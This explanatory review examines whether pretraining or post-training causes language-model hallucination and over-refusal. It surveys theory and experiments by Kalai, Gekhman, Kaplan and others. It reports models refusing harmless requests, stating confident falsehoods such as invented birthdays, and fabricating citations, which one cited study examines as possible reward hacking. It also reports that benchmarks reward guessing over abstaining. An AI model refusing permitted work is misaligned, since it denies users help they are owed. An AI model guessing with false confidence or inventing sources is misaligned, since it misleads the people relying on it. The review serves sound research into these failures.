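# Does post-training cause hallucination and over-refusal in language models, or does pretraining?

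## Training stages and the two kinds of failure

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained in several stages, first a long one on an enormous amount of text, then shorter ones on examples, comparisons and rewards. Two well-known failures of these assistants are hallucination, which means stating falsehoods in the same fluent tone as facts, and over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests.

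Researchers disagree about which training stage causes hallucination and over-refusal. Some attribute hallucination to pretraining, the long first stage, and argue that a model fitted to text will make errors whatever happens later. Others attribute it to post-training, the later stages that turn the text predictor into an assistant. Over-refusal seems easier to attribute to post-training, since developers deliberately teach models to refuse, but some researchers find the beginnings of refusal in models that have not yet had that teaching. Developers need to know the cause to decide which part of training to change.

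### From text predictor to assistant

Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its data, code and intermediate models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one complete training run, from raw text to finished assistant.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely, by minimising the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. Olmo 3's corpus contained up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, scientific PDFs and code. The training signal doesn't label sentences as true or false, so a false sentence produces the same kind of update as a true one.

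Mid-training keeps the training signal from pretraining but changes the data. Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialised data, often including instructions, with general text. About 6% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mix were instructions with responses, and about 8% were "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning written by other models.

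This blurs the idea of a base model, which is a model before post-training. Part of Olmo 3's mid-training data came from the fine-tuning set of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3, and the Olmo team later reused Tülu 3's safety prompts in post-training. So the Olmo 3 base model had probably been trained on refusals before post-training began.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. It uses pairs of a prompt and a model response, about 2.3 million of them for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers. Roughly 90,000 of the prompts came from three safety collections. The model is still trained to predict the next token, with two changes described by Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) in *Position*. Special markers show where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins, and only the tokens of the response count towards the loss. The model learns to imitate these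 responses, including their facts and habits, whether or not it acquired the underlying knowledge in pretraining. Small quirks in the data can affect the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an earlier Olmo model, reports that the developers removed examples mentioning a "date cutoff" from one SFT mix because those examples were associated with models inventing cutoff dates.

Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between responses. In its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), each training item contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, measured against the model at the start of the stage. Olmo 3 used 200,000 such pairs. Most of the contrast within them came from using a large model to write the preferred response and a much smaller one to write the rejected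 response. Because the training signal is relative, a preferred response can still contain a false statement.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to each prompt and an automatic check scores them, with no example responses to imitate. For mathematics, the check returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The group's average score is then subtracted from each response's score. If two of eight responses are right, the average is 0.25, so each right response gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes the right ones more probable. An "I don't know" would score 0, the same as a wrong answer. Olmo 3's reasoning version trained on about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Another language model graded many of the chat responses from 0 to 1.

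Each stage starts from the final model of the stage before it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of a small OLMo 2 model, also saved copies of the model every 200 to 1,000 updates. Researchers can run the same test on saved models from every stage to see where a failure appears.

### Wrong answers, missing answers and refusals

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate hallucination by asking a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July (or 7 March, depending on how the date is read), 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn.

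A model abstains when it declines to answer because it does not know the answer or because the question has none. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. It counted a reply as an abstention if the model said it was not certain of the figure without checking a reliable source. It counted "28.0 million Btu per short ton" as an error, because the correct figure is 24.8. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts replies that point out what is wrong with the question as abstentions.

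Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, define refusal, by contrast, as declining a harmful or disallowed request for safety reasons, even where the model could comply. For example, a model might refuse to give instructions for building a bomb. A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, presumably in that case because of the word "kill".

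Abstentions and refusals can look alike. Lim and colleagues took one harmless trivia question, about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, and altered the models' internal activations to produce each kind of reply. When they pushed Google's Gemma 3 towards abstention, it called this a trick question and denied that either man had children. When they pushed it towards refusal, it described itself as a "helpful and harmless" assistant and declined, saying the answer would be sexually suggestive. The first reply is false, since both men had children with Cleopatra, so an abstention can itself contain a hallucination.

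The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses "abstention" to cover ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values, so the term includes safety refusals. Readers have to check which of these an "abstention rate" includes.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, if it assigns a probability of 70% to each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be right. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, it gives each date about 0.3% and is right about 0.3% of the time, so it is well calibrated even though nearly all its answers are wrong.

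### Four things that studies count as hallucination

Much of the disagreement over training stages comes from differing definitions of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the broadest definition, which covers any plausible falsehood. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to trivia questions by counting any answer that differs from the reference answer as a hallucination. Under a rival definition, a statement is a hallucination if neither the training data nor the prompt supports it. A model that faithfully repeats a myth from its web training data hallucinates under the first definition but not the second. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, therefore argue that every evaluation should declare its "reference world", the source of truth used to judge the output.

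Even when the correct answer is not in dispute, the broad measure mixes ignorance with willingness to guess. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, so a model can lower its rate by answering fewer of them. The effect can be large. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7% because Llama abstained far more often.

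*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination much more narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The base model scores zero by definition, however many falsehoods it produces. This measure captures the damage from fine-tuning well but misses errors about anything the model never knew, so a study that uses it cannot show that pretraining causes hallucination.

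Other researchers count the answers that a model gave when it should have abstained. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the hallucination rate in those words. One of its tests has 100 questions with the supporting evidence removed, so the model should abstain on all of them, and any answer counts as a hallucination even if it happens to be true. Jackson and colleagues use a milder version, dividing the wrong answers by all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including those where it abstained. The resulting rate can be much higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 81% on their test, but it answered 39% of the questions correctly, so it got about half of all the questions wrong.

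Finally, some studies count only the errors that a model makes with high probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer and sets the threshold at 0.95. It focuses on these errors because a system can catch less probable ones by checking the probability, but would miss those that are near-certain. The threshold greatly changes the measured effect of post-training. Across 22,267 questions, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers rose 14% after post-training, from 12,036 to 13,761, while those above the threshold rose 35-fold, from 50 to 1,768.

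A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge on identical behaviour. Model A, a base model, has learned the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions but answers all of them, so it gets 500 wrong. Model B is A after post-training. It has lost 50 of the 500 facts and now gets those questions wrong, but it has learned to abstain on 50 of the questions that A got wrong. B therefore also gets 500 wrong, 450 that A got wrong and 50 that A got right.

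| What the study counts | Model A | Model B | Verdict on post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | No effect |
| Wrong answers to questions A got right | 0 of 500 | 50 of 500 (10%) | Harmful |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 500 of 500 (100%) | 500 of 550 (91%) | Helpful |
| Wrong answers with probability 0.95 or more | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the probabilities |

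Two measures from the same benchmark can rank models differently. Jackson and colleagues also compute an index that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, scaled from −100 to 100. Model B has a better hallucination rate than model A but a worse index score, −5 compared with 0.

### Creating, amplifying and failing to remove

"Post-training causes hallucination" can mean that post-training creates new errors, amplifies existing ones, or fails to remove them. In Model B, post-training created the 50 new errors and failed to remove the 450 old ones. The example doesn't include the probabilities needed to tell whether post-training also amplified the old errors. If Model A gave its wrong answers a probability of 0.4 and Model B gives the same answers 0.97, post-training made those errors harder to catch without increasing their number.

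The claims need different evidence. To show that a training stage creates a failure, a researcher has to remove the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a mix of facts it knew and facts it did not, and its accuracy on other facts it had known ended at 78%. Without the unfamiliar facts in the training set, accuracy ended at 96%. This suggests that the unfamiliar facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the lower accuracy.

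Post-training can only amplify a failure that is already measurable in the base model. Huang and colleagues found a small one in their five base models, each of which made between 38 and 104 errors with near certainty. Simhi and colleagues found that both pretrained and instruction-tuned models gave confident wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. Post-training therefore cannot be the only origin of such errors.

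Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training fails to remove errors because benchmarks reward guessing. They observe that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero, so developers who tune models to these scores have little reason to train the guessing out. On this account, errors can begin in pretraining but persist because of post-training and the tests that guide it.

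The same distinctions apply to over-refusal. If a base model explains how to kill a frozen process and its assistant version declines, post-training created the refusal. If the base model already declined sometimes, having learned to from assistant transcripts in its pretraining data, and the assistant version declines more often, post-training amplified the behavior. If the rate doesn't change, post-training failed to teach the model to distinguish dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

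Subtracting a base model's errors from those of its post-trained version doesn't reliably isolate the effect of post-training. Chan and colleagues stress that base models are trained to produce likely text, which includes wrong answers. A textbook may print a common mistake in order to explain it, so a base model's wrong answer may be a likely continuation of that kind of text rather than a failed attempt to answer. The prompt format also affects the comparison, since base models usually need worked examples in the prompt while assistants are built for a chat format. Huang and colleagues counted 1,630 near-certain errors from the post-trained Mistral-7B with the chat format, but 864 with the plain prompt they gave the base model, which made 63. The format therefore accounts for close to half of the apparent damage, and the rest still needs an explanation.

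## The view that hallucination begins in pretraining

The case for this view is mainly mathematical. Its proponents prove that, under certain conditions, a base model trained on text with no false statements will still produce false statements. Real training text contains errors, which they expect to raise the model's error rate further.

Kalai and Vempala published the first version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They start from the difference between predicting text and generating it. Their example is a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. People write many sentences like this, so a phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if a model writes whole sentences by sampling from the same probabilities, it makes up the woman, the restaurant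 and the day, and the result is almost certainly false.

What a stranger had for lunch is an arbitrary fact, meaning that a reader can't infer it from a rule if the training text omits it. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must state falsehoods of this kind at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If half of the facts about lunches appear exactly once, at least roughly half of the lunches the model describes will be invented. They found no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that recur in the data, or about arithmetic, which follows rules.

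*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., September 2025) extends this result. Its proof covers errors of every kind and accounts for prompts and "I don't know" answers.

### From writing statements to judging them

The proof compares generating valid statements with labelling given statements as valid or erroneous, a task Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". They show that a base model's error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when labelling. Anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart therefore also causes the model to generate false ones.

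A finite set of plausible strings consists of valid strings, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" belongs to V. The training text is error-free, so the probability distribution it comes from, p, gives no probability to E. The base model is another distribution, p̂, which pretraining pushes towards p. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

Half of the Is-It-Valid test items come from p, and their correct label is "valid". The other half are strings picked uniformly at random from E, and their correct label is "error". Nobody trains the language model to do this labelling, but its probabilities can do the job. The rule is to label a string "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of error strings, and "error" otherwise. The share of test items that this rule mislabels is err_iiv. The bound is then:

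err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it puts above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to those same strings.

The proof deals separately with strings above and below the threshold. The model assigns each error string above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, but the string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test items. Each such string therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

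Below the threshold, the mislabelled items are valid strings to which the model assigns too little probability. If their total probability in the training distribution is q, they make up q/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model assigns a total probability of at least q − δ to everything below the threshold. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least q − δ − |V|/|E|, must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

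Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because of the training loss. Suppose the model assigns A a probability of 60%, but its probability in real text is 50%. Scaling down the model's probabilities in A would then lower the loss, so the loss is not at a minimum. They show that δ equals the magnitude of the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so δ is zero at a minimum. A small δ is a weak kind of calibration because it concerns a single threshold.

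In a hypothetical case that illustrates each term, the training data contain nothing about one person's birthday. In the wider distribution the data come from, 80% of replies to a question about it give the right date and 20% say "I don't know". There are two valid replies and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005 and the threshold is about 0.27%.

| Model | 2·err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
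|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains 20% of the time, otherwise picks a date at random | 0.80 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Always abstains | 0.80 | 0.80 | None | 0 |
| Always answers 1 January, which is wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | 1 |

Pretraining tends to produce the model that mostly guesses. That model abstains 20% of the time because that is the rate in the text, whether or not it has any information about the person. This helps to explain why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in the later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that removing errors from the corpus and adding abstentions would not resolve most hallucinations.

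The other two models are badly calibrated, so the bound sets no minimum for their error rates, which are 0% and 100%. Losing calibration makes it possible for a model to stop hallucinating, but it can also make the model worse.

### Birthdays that appear once

To calculate the bound, Kalai and colleagues need to know how hard the labelling task is. For arbitrary facts, they estimate this with a method due to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday comes up only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. This rate estimates the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new, so people whose birthdays the corpus omits probably account for about a fifth of all birthday mentions.

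A model can't have learned the answer to a question that its training data never answered. The proof therefore treats the right date as if someone drew it at random after training had finished. Whatever labels the model's probabilities give to the possible dates, they will on average be wrong half the time on such a question. The main bound doubles that half, so each unanswered question counts in full towards err. The result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

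err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% figure is the limit for a very large corpus. With perfect calibration, the formula gives a lower bound of about 18% for 100 million examples, about 8% for one million, and no useful bound for 10,000.

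The birthdays that appear only once in the corpus measure how much the corpus leaves out, and a model needn't get those birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, including the one-offs, and guesses only about the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much. The percentage applies when users ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text, so a user who asks mainly about obscure people would see more errors.

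The theory fits some everyday observations. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and most capitals appear many times in any large corpus. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues add that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave parentheses unmatched, which they attribute to the kinds of pattern in the data. According to Kalai and colleagues, an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

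The labelling task can be hard because facts are missing, but also because the model represents the problem badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. The error therefore came from how DeepSeek-V3 processed the question, not from a gap in the data.

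### Why errors survive post-training

Kalai and colleagues note that several post-training methods reduce hallucination, especially when it involves common misconceptions or conspiracy theories. They blame the remaining errors on benchmarks that reward guessing over abstaining.

Web search doesn't remove that incentive, because some searches will still find nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that an "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

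Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on most questions. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would rank o4-mini higher even though it made more than three times as many errors.

Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t and let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability c of being right can then expect c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. At 70% the average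 is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and abstaining is better. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

The *Nature* version adds an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise, the model abstained. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions but also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that removes most errors. When questions came with a stated penalty of one point per error, the method raised every model's score.

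It also raised every score when the models were told in the question that errors carried no penalty, but that comparison is less informative because the method was different. When their two answers disagreed, the models picked the better one instead of abstaining.

The same experiment gives some evidence of how overconfident finished assistants are. With penalties of 3 and 9 points stated in the question, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

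### How much the argument establishes

The bound is strong only for models that are close to calibrated. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in a heading in the 2025 paper, "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." They note that a system combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. In the 2026 version, they also write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", since a model that has stopped hallucinating can no longer match the probabilities of its training text. OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, but it measured this on multiple-choice questions, which is a different measure from δ.

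The theorem implies that pretraining causes some hallucinations, but it doesn't rule out post-training as another cause. It sets a lower bound on the base model's error rate, and errors could then become more or less common during post-training. The argument about grading suggests one way they could become more common. The guessing model in the table above is wrong 80% of the time because it abstains on the other 20%. If a developer tuned it purely for accuracy, it would stop abstaining and be wrong 99.7% of the time. By a simple count of wrong answers, post-training would have created new hallucinations, even though the model would have lost no information about the birthday.

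The 2025 paper also says that current post-training may make some hallucinations worse. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, says more firmly in its summary of a talk Vempala gave on his work with Kalai and colleagues that post-training "worsens" the problem by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Citing this work as proof that hallucination comes from pretraining alone leaves out what it says about post-training.

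The half about post-training has weaker support, however. The proof about grading identifies the best strategy for a test-taker who wants points, but it doesn't show that training moves models towards that strategy, or how far. In the talk, Vempala described the work with Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical". The experiment added in 2026 shows that accuracy scores can make a useful fix look bad, but it involved no training. To show that such scores cause hallucination, someone would have to train two copies of a model in the same way, except for the penalty on wrong answers, and compare them.

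One result in the 2026 paper does suggest that willingness to guess matters a great deal. When the question included a statement that errors would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its accuracy also rose, from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the extra errors can't reflect a loss of knowledge.

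Critics have also questioned how the theory defines truth. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, points out that the earlier paper's framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could have produced. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. This objection matters less for the 2025 proof, which holds for any division of plausible strings into valid ones and errors, as long as the training text contains no errors.

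In *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, the blogger russabbott objects that OpenAI's account confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. Pretraining does reward likely text whether or not it is true, but OpenAI's proof doesn't require the model to be trained for truth. The proof uses the model's probabilities as a classifier and derives what follows when they separate true statements from false ones poorly.

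The assumptions about facts are more restrictive. Kalai and Vempala require that, after training, no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. This fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and correctly guess lunches that weren't in its training data. The 2025 version likewise assumes that each right answer is random and independent of the rest. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but many facts people ask about are partly predictable from other facts, and for those the singleton rate may overstate the errors.

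Invented citations are the hardest case for the theory. Authors and publishers advertise their work on web pages, CVs and indexes, so most references should appear in the training data several times. Kalai and Vempala concluded in 2023 that there was no statistical need for models to invent references, yet models were notorious for doing so. Kalai and colleagues reply that a lower bound on errors doesn't rule out more of them, and they suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. The cause would then still be in the base model, but they don't test this explanation.

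Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base and post-trained versions of openly available models on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models. The three original base models fabricated less when asked, but Qwen2.5-72B, a base model added later, fabricated more.

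Gaps in pretraining alone can't easily explain a rise of that size, since each post-trained model started from a base model with the same gaps. But the rise doesn't prove that post-training rewarded fabrication. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may simply have become better at following instructions. A model that supplies references when asked has more opportunities to invent them than one that ignores the request.

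## The view that fine-tuning creates factual errors

In an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman conjectured that SFT trains a model to make things up when the example answers contain facts it hasn't learned. This would be one explanation for errors that appear only after post-training. The university released the lecture as the podcast *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

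According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning how to read from it. Suppose one training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi". If that fact is in the graph, the model learns to answer from the graph. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If *Solo* is missing from the graph, training on this example teaches the model to give answers that the graph doesn't contain. Fact-checking the examples wouldn't help, because the answer is correct. The people who write the examples would need to know which facts are in the graph, which they usually don't.

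Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that the *Solo* example does harm only if the model generalises from it. The model could just memorise that one answer, but if it generalises, it learns to answer other questions even when it lacks the information.

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, had already described the statistics behind this. Let h be something the human writer knows and the model doesn't, and x the text the writer produces. A model that imitates the writer well will produce x with probability

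P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over the possible values of h.

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing a value for h and then writing as if the guess were knowledge. If the writer knows a birthday and states it plainly, the model will pick a date and state it just as plainly.

Gao's argument also applies to pretraining. People who write web pages know things that the model doesn't, and Gao saw the problem in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were base models. The conjecture therefore needs evidence that SFT makes the problem worse. A commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed to evidence against it in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-authored. The fine-tuned models in that paper hallucinated less than the base models. But the comparison covered tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt, so it is weak evidence about facts a model has to recall.

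### Varying the share of unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on questions made from Wikidata entries and varied how many of them the model could already answer. Most later work builds on this experiment.

To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question in ten different prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For every prompt they collected one "greedy" answer, built from the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

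| Category | Answers from the base model | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
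| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. They tested each model at early stopping, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked (after 5 to 10 passes through the data), and again after 50 passes, when the model reproduced every training answer.

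A model trained on more unknown facts also sees fewer known ones, which could by itself lower its accuracy. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained models on the same sets with the unknown examples deleted. At early stopping, deleting them made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained on unknown facts did clearly worse than those that weren't, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. This timing fits how the models learned, since they picked up the known examples quickly but had learned only a small fraction of the unknown ones by early stopping.

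A fitted line summarises the relationship:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K is the number of known examples that the model has learned to answer, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. Once the model has learned all of it, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. If it has learned the known half and none of the unknown half, the prediction is 40.6%. The measured figures for this mix were 38.8% after 50 passes and 43.0% at early stopping. Both are about 2.4 points above the line, but the gap between them is almost exactly as predicted. (Accuracy is low throughout because the test includes many questions that the model can't answer.)

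The damage was far greater when every training example was unknown. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes. These questions weren't in the training set, so the model was losing facts it had learned in pretraining.

The effect also appeared on seven kinds of question absent from the training data, with a smaller slope of −3.0 for unknown facts. Training a model on answers it didn't know to "Where is this place?" could make it worse at "Who founded this company?" Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer without drawing on its knowledge, as Schulman had conjectured.

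However, their main test can't directly show whether a model has become more willing to guess when it knows nothing, which was Schulman's main concern. The models answered every question, and the score counted only right and wrong answers, so a lower score shows that a model recalls less of what it knew.

### Forgetting known facts

Kaplan and colleagues treat the effect as forgetting. Their experiment with and without unfamiliar facts, mentioned earlier, used Qwen 2.5-1.5B and a mix of 8,000 facts that the model could reliably reproduce and 8,000 that it could not reproduce.

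Accuracy on the held-out facts, which the model already knew but which were not in the training data, peaked at 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned them. Accuracy did not fall like this when the training data contained no unknown facts. The same pattern appeared in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. This replication is important because Gekhman and colleagues had tested only one model.

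Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less reliably. On MaybeKnown questions, it fell by 18 to 19 points in the two larger models. A test restricted to well-known facts therefore understates the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues could prevent most of the loss with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy of it, and continued training on the full mix with a second term in the loss:

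loss = prediction loss + λ · KL(frozen copy ‖ model)

The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and λ, set to 1, is the term's weight. The model learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary SFT, and held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below its peak. Learning new facts therefore doesn't have to destroy old ones. Limiting how much the model's parameters changed, instead of its outputs, worked much less well, leaving final accuracy between 78% and 84%.

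### Three explanations of the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. The first is that the model copies the behaviour in its training examples, which all have answers, so it learns to answer whether or not it knows. The second is limited capacity, with new facts pushing out old ones as the model fills up. The third is interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things.

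To separate these explanations, they taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some place names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If copied behaviour causes the damage, both kinds of name should do equal harm, because the model is answering questions about unknown places either way. If limited capacity is the cause, the damage should grow with the number of facts for both kinds of name.

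Learning a million new facts lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points when the new places had name-like labels, and by about 4 points when they had random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. Replacing the countries in the answers with invented names or random codes hardly changed either result, so the damage depended on the names of the places rather than the answers.

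Two conditions replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters and gave intermediate results. The table shows the loss from 10,000 new facts next to the similarity between the base model's internal representations of the new names and of real cities. A similarity of 1 would mean that the representations point in the same direction.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
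|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place x has an internal vector k_x, each country y has a vector u_y, and a matrix W stores the associations between them. The score of country y for place x is u_yᵀ W k_x, and the model gives the country with the highest score. A training step on a new place j with answer a changes the score of country y for an old place h by

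η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The first bracket is how strongly the step favours country y, and the second is how much the two places overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the names have similar vectors. The model forgets where Milan is once Greece overtakes Italy. If the overlap were zero, the score for Milan wouldn't change.

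Many such steps partly cancel out. The remaining disturbance grows with the square root of the product of the number of new facts and their mean squared overlap, so it takes a hundred times as many facts with a tenth of the overlap to cause the same disturbance.

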